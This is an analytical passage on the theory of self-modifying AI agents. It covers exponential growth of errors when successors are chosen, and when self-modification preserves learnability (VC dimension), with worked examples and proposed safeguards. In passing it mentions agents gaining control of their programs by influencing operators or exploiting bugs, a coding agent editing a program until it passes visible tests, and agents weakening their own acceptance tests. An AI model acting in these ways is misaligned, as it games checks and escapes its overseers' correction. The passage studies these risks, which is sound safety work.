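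## How small errors in choosing modifications grow

An agent that judges successors by estimates or trials will sometimes install one that is slightly worse than the program it replaces. Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues does not cover this agent because it assumes perfect choices. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak keep the same model but let the agent make small mistakes. Some kinds of mistake do no more harm late in the agent's life than they could at the start, but the harm from mistakes in choosing can grow exponentially over time.

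### Four imperfect agents

Tětek and colleagues measure the agent's loss at step $t$ as the highest expected value attainable from that step onwards, minus the expected value of what the agent and its successors will actually do. Both values are calculated as of step $t$, so a loss at step 100 counts in full, even if the agent gave that step almost no weight at the start.

| Agent | Imperfection | Limit on its loss at step $t$ |
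|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$-optimizer | Its chosen action is worth up to $\epsilon$ less than the best one | $\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$, on average |
| $\epsilon$-misaligned | Its utility function is off by up to $\epsilon$ at any history | $\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$ |
| $\epsilon$-ignorant | Its probability for any set of next percepts is off by up to $\epsilon$ | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$ |
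| Impatient | Its discount factor $\gamma$ is lower than the correct one, $\gamma^*$ | About $\frac{2(\gamma^*)^{-1/\log_2\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma^*}$ |

(The paper omits the minus sign in the last exponent, but its derivation requires one.) Only the first limit depends on $t$.

### A loss too distant to matter

Suppose an agent is an $\epsilon$-optimizer at step 1, and its successors lose $\delta$ on average from step $t$ onwards. At step 1 that loss has weight $\gamma^{t-1}$, so it makes the agent's first choice worse by at least $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The first choice can fall short of the best by at most $\epsilon$. Therefore

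$$\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \epsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \le \frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}.$$

The agent also can't lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that anyone could earn. Together these two limits give Theorem 7. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit grows roughly tenfold every 22 steps:

| Step | Limit on the average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
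| 67 | 10, which is everything |

An agent can come close to this limit. Suppose a world has two buttons, one of which earns 1 per step while the other earns nothing. The agent's first program presses the good button and installs a successor that does the same, and so on for 66 steps. The 67th program presses the bad button forever. Measured from step 1, the loss from this failure is only $0.9^{66} \times 10 \approx 0.0096$, which is within the agent's tolerance, but by step 67 the loss is 10. If the failure came one step earlier, the loss measured from step 1 would be 0.0106, which exceeds the tolerance.

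The programs before the 67th never press the wrong button. Each one's loss comes entirely from its successors, and it discounts that loss by one step, so the next program's loss is about 11% larger than its own.

Choosing more accurately delays the problem only a little. If $\epsilon$ falls to 0.001, the limit reaches 10 at step 89 instead of step 67. Keeping the limit below 1 at step 1,000 would require an $\epsilon$ of about $2 \times 10^{-46}$. Patience helps more. A more patient agent, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, can't lose everything on average until step 918.

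Because Theorem 7 limits only the average loss, a rare disaster can come much sooner. The faulty chess program described earlier plays worthlessly forever after one particular reply. If that reply has a probability of only 0.1%, installing the program is worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.999 \times 6 = 5.9946$, just 0.0054 less than keeping the old one, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 may install it. If the opponent then makes that reply, the agent gets nothing from step 2 onwards. Tětek and colleagues give a similar example that works for any $\epsilon$ above zero.

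### Errors that do not grow

The other three agents choose perfectly by their own standard, meaning their own utility function, beliefs and discount factor. That standard is slightly wrong, but Theorem 16 still applies relative to it, so their successors also choose perfectly by the same standard. The agent is therefore no further from the correct standard at step 1,000 than it was at step 1.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the misaligned agent can lose at most 0.2. It loses that much if one action is really worth 1 per step and another 0.98, but its utility function gives both 0.99 and it always takes the worse one, losing 0.02 at every step. Even if a coin toss decides the direction of each error, there is an environment in which the expected loss is 0.05.

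For the ignorant agent, the formula limits the loss to about 1.65. This limit is higher because errors in prediction accumulate. If the agent is wrong by 1% about each percept, its probabilities for what happens over the next fifty steps can be off by about 39%. In the proof's example, the agent receives a utility of 1 per step until an action fails. One action is safe and another fails 2% of the time, but the agent believes both fail 1% of the time. If it always takes the risky action, it loses about 1.7, slightly more than the formula allows. The formula leaves out the risk at the first step because it treats that step's utility as already settled. Including that risk raises the limit to about 1.83.

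A limit that doesn't grow may still be large. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9. It can choose to receive 1 per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and 1 per step forever. It values the first option at 5.2 and the second at 4.8, so it takes the first. With the correct discount factor, the options are worth 6.8 and 93.2. The agent's first decision loses about 86 out of a possible 100 without any self-modification.

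The ignorant agent is mistaken only about percepts, since the model assumes that every agent knows what its possible successors would do. Misjudging a successor is an error in choosing, so the growing limit applies. This is the most worrying case in practice, because an agent is especially likely to misjudge a successor it can't simulate.

### What happens to the fixed counterpart

The agent with the two buttons has a fixed counterpart, the policy that presses the good button for 66 steps and the bad one after that. The two agents behave identically and so have the same loss at every step. Exponential deterioration is therefore consistent with the equivalence theorem.

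These fixed counterparts differ from the fixed agents people usually have in mind, which run the same search at every step. If each move chosen by that search loses at most 0.001, the agent loses at most $0.001/(1-0.9) = 0.01$ from any point in its life, so it is an $\epsilon$-optimizer at every history. The counterpart is an $\epsilon$-optimizer only at step 1, because its loss has risen to 0.0106 by step 2.

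Tětek and colleagues overlook this difference in Theorem 14, which combines the four kinds of error. They assume only that the agent is an $\epsilon$-optimizer at the start, and conclude that without self-modification it remains one. The fixed counterpart is a counterexample, since it never modifies itself yet does not remain an $\epsilon$-optimizer. Their comparison is correct if the fixed agent chooses nearly optimally at every history. Permission to self-modify then matters because it lets the agent stop running the search that kept its later choices good.

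### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem describes the worst case. Under its assumptions, an agent can install a successor that fails at step 67, but has no reason to prefer one. At the start, the agent values everything from that step onwards at less than 0.01, which is within its tolerance, so how well it does after that depends on which successors it happens to consider. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will do this badly. They suggest studying models in which errors have a probability distribution instead of a strict maximum.

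An agent that could adjust only a few settings, rather than install any named policy, might have no possible successor bad enough to reach the limit. But Tětek and colleagues expect that an agent in a complex world could eventually gain almost complete control over its program, for example by influencing its operators or exploiting bugs.

A simple safeguard would be for the agent never to modify itself. It would lose no utility by this in the model, but a real agent may need a faster program. A real agent might be more cautious about modifications if it knew how large its errors were, though it could make similar errors when estimating their size.

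The exponential growth comes entirely from discounting. If every step of a finite lifetime has equal weight, the same argument limits the loss to $\epsilon$ at every step. A small $\epsilon$ is then hard to achieve, since an error of 0.001 per step adds up to 1 over a thousand steps. With discounting, anyone who weighs the future as the agent does at step 1 loses at most $\epsilon$ overall, so the growth matters little to them. It is a serious problem for designers who care about the long run and use discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation.

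Finally, nobody corrects the agent. If operators intervened every 22 steps to restore a program within 0.01 of the best, the average loss would stay below 0.1. Operators might instead give feedback for the agent to learn from, but this works only if the agent's modifications have left it able to learn.

### Losing the ability to learn

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, examine when self-modification preserves the conditions for learning. They originally called the paper *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it under the new title in 2026. Their agent learns to predict labels from examples drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. It can modify itself along five axes:

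| Axis | What the agent changes | Effect on the predictors it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How it updates its predictor | None, if the set of predictors stays fixed |
| Representational | The set of predictors itself | Can enlarge the set directly |
| Architectural | How information flows between its parts | Can enlarge the set indirectly |
| Substrate | The computer and memory it runs on | Matters only if it changes what the agent can compute or express |
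| Metacognitive | How it selects and approves changes | Mainly restricts which sets it reaches |

The agent makes a change only if it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. This rule gives little protection if utility measures how well the agent fits the examples it already has. Suppose the agent classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. Given 20 examples labelled by coin toss, a polynomial of degree 19 can reproduce every label, but it will be right about new points only half the time. An agent that raises the degree one step at a time can improve its fit without improving its predictions. Wang and colleagues call this conflict between what makes an agent accept a change and what it needs in order to learn the "utility-learning tension". They see the same pattern in a coding agent that keeps editing a program until it passes the visible tests.

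Their condition uses the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of predictors is. It is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way, which for polynomials of degree up to $d$ on a line is $d+1$. Theorem 1 concerns the usual guarantee in learning theory, that with enough examples the learner will probably come close to the best predictor in its set, where "enough" does not depend on the distribution. The guarantee survives self-modification if and only if

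$$\text{VC}\Big(\bigcup_{H\ \text{reachable}} H\Big) < \infty,$$

where the union covers every set of predictors that the agent's way of modifying itself could lead to. Limiting each set separately isn't enough. A set with one predictor has VC dimension 0, but infinitely many such sets can together label any number of points in every possible way.

Both halves of the proof use classical results. If the union has VC dimension at most $K$, then with probability $1-\delta$ every predictor's error rate on $m$ examples is close to its true error rate. The gap is at most about

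$$\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

apart from a constant factor. With $K = 10$, $m = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 0.11. With $K = 1{,}000$ it is about 1, so the measured error rate guarantees nothing. If the VC dimension is infinite, then however many examples the agent has, there are larger sets of points that its predictors can label in every way. The labels it has seen then leave the remaining ones completely open.

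Wang and colleagues point out that a learner which switches between update rules still follows a single rule from histories to updates. It therefore has a fixed counterpart. To guarantee that this counterpart learns, we must count all the predictors it might eventually use, including those it could not express at the start.

An agent that loses this guarantee may still learn well. For example, it might raise the degree of its polynomials only as it collects more data. The union of the polynomial classes it uses over its lifetime would have infinite VC dimension, but it could have a useful guarantee at every stage. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise much better than such worst-case limits suggest. They prove that some agents will modify themselves in ways that lose the guarantee, but those agents get extra utility for increasing their VC dimension and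 can always do so without fitting the data less well. The published paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

The proposed safeguard accepts a change only if the new set of predictors lies within a larger set that was fixed in advance and has a limited VC dimension. The new predictor must also beat the old one by a sufficient margin on separate validation data. Suppose measured error rates are within 3 percentage points of the true ones, and designers want every change to lower the true error rate by at least 2 points. The measured rate must then fall by at least $2 \times 3 + 2 = 8$ points. If the true error rate starts at 30% and the best possible is 10%, the agent can make at most ten changes. But the safeguard may reject a change that would have lowered the true error rate by 5 points.

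The safeguard fails if the agent can weaken the tests. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the tests stay fixed, that something outside the agent enforces them, or that any change to them preserves the limit on the VC dimension. The last option needs another check on changes to the tests, which leads to a regress that Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved.

Limiting the VC dimension doesn't ensure that the agent can still learn if it gives up too much memory. Suppose it has to learn a threshold $k$ from whole numbers labelled by whether they are at least $k$. The set of threshold predictors has VC dimension 1, and an ordinary computer can learn the threshold. If the agent moves to a machine with only 50 possible states, it can end up with at most 50 different predictors, which is too few for the infinitely many thresholds it might have to learn.

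*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* applies these results to human feedback, written principles and safety tests. Its conference abstract calls the loss of the ability to learn from correction "structural incorrigibility". The concern is reasonable, but Theorem 1 does not establish it, because the theorem assumes that examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, while operators choose their corrections in response to what the agent has done.
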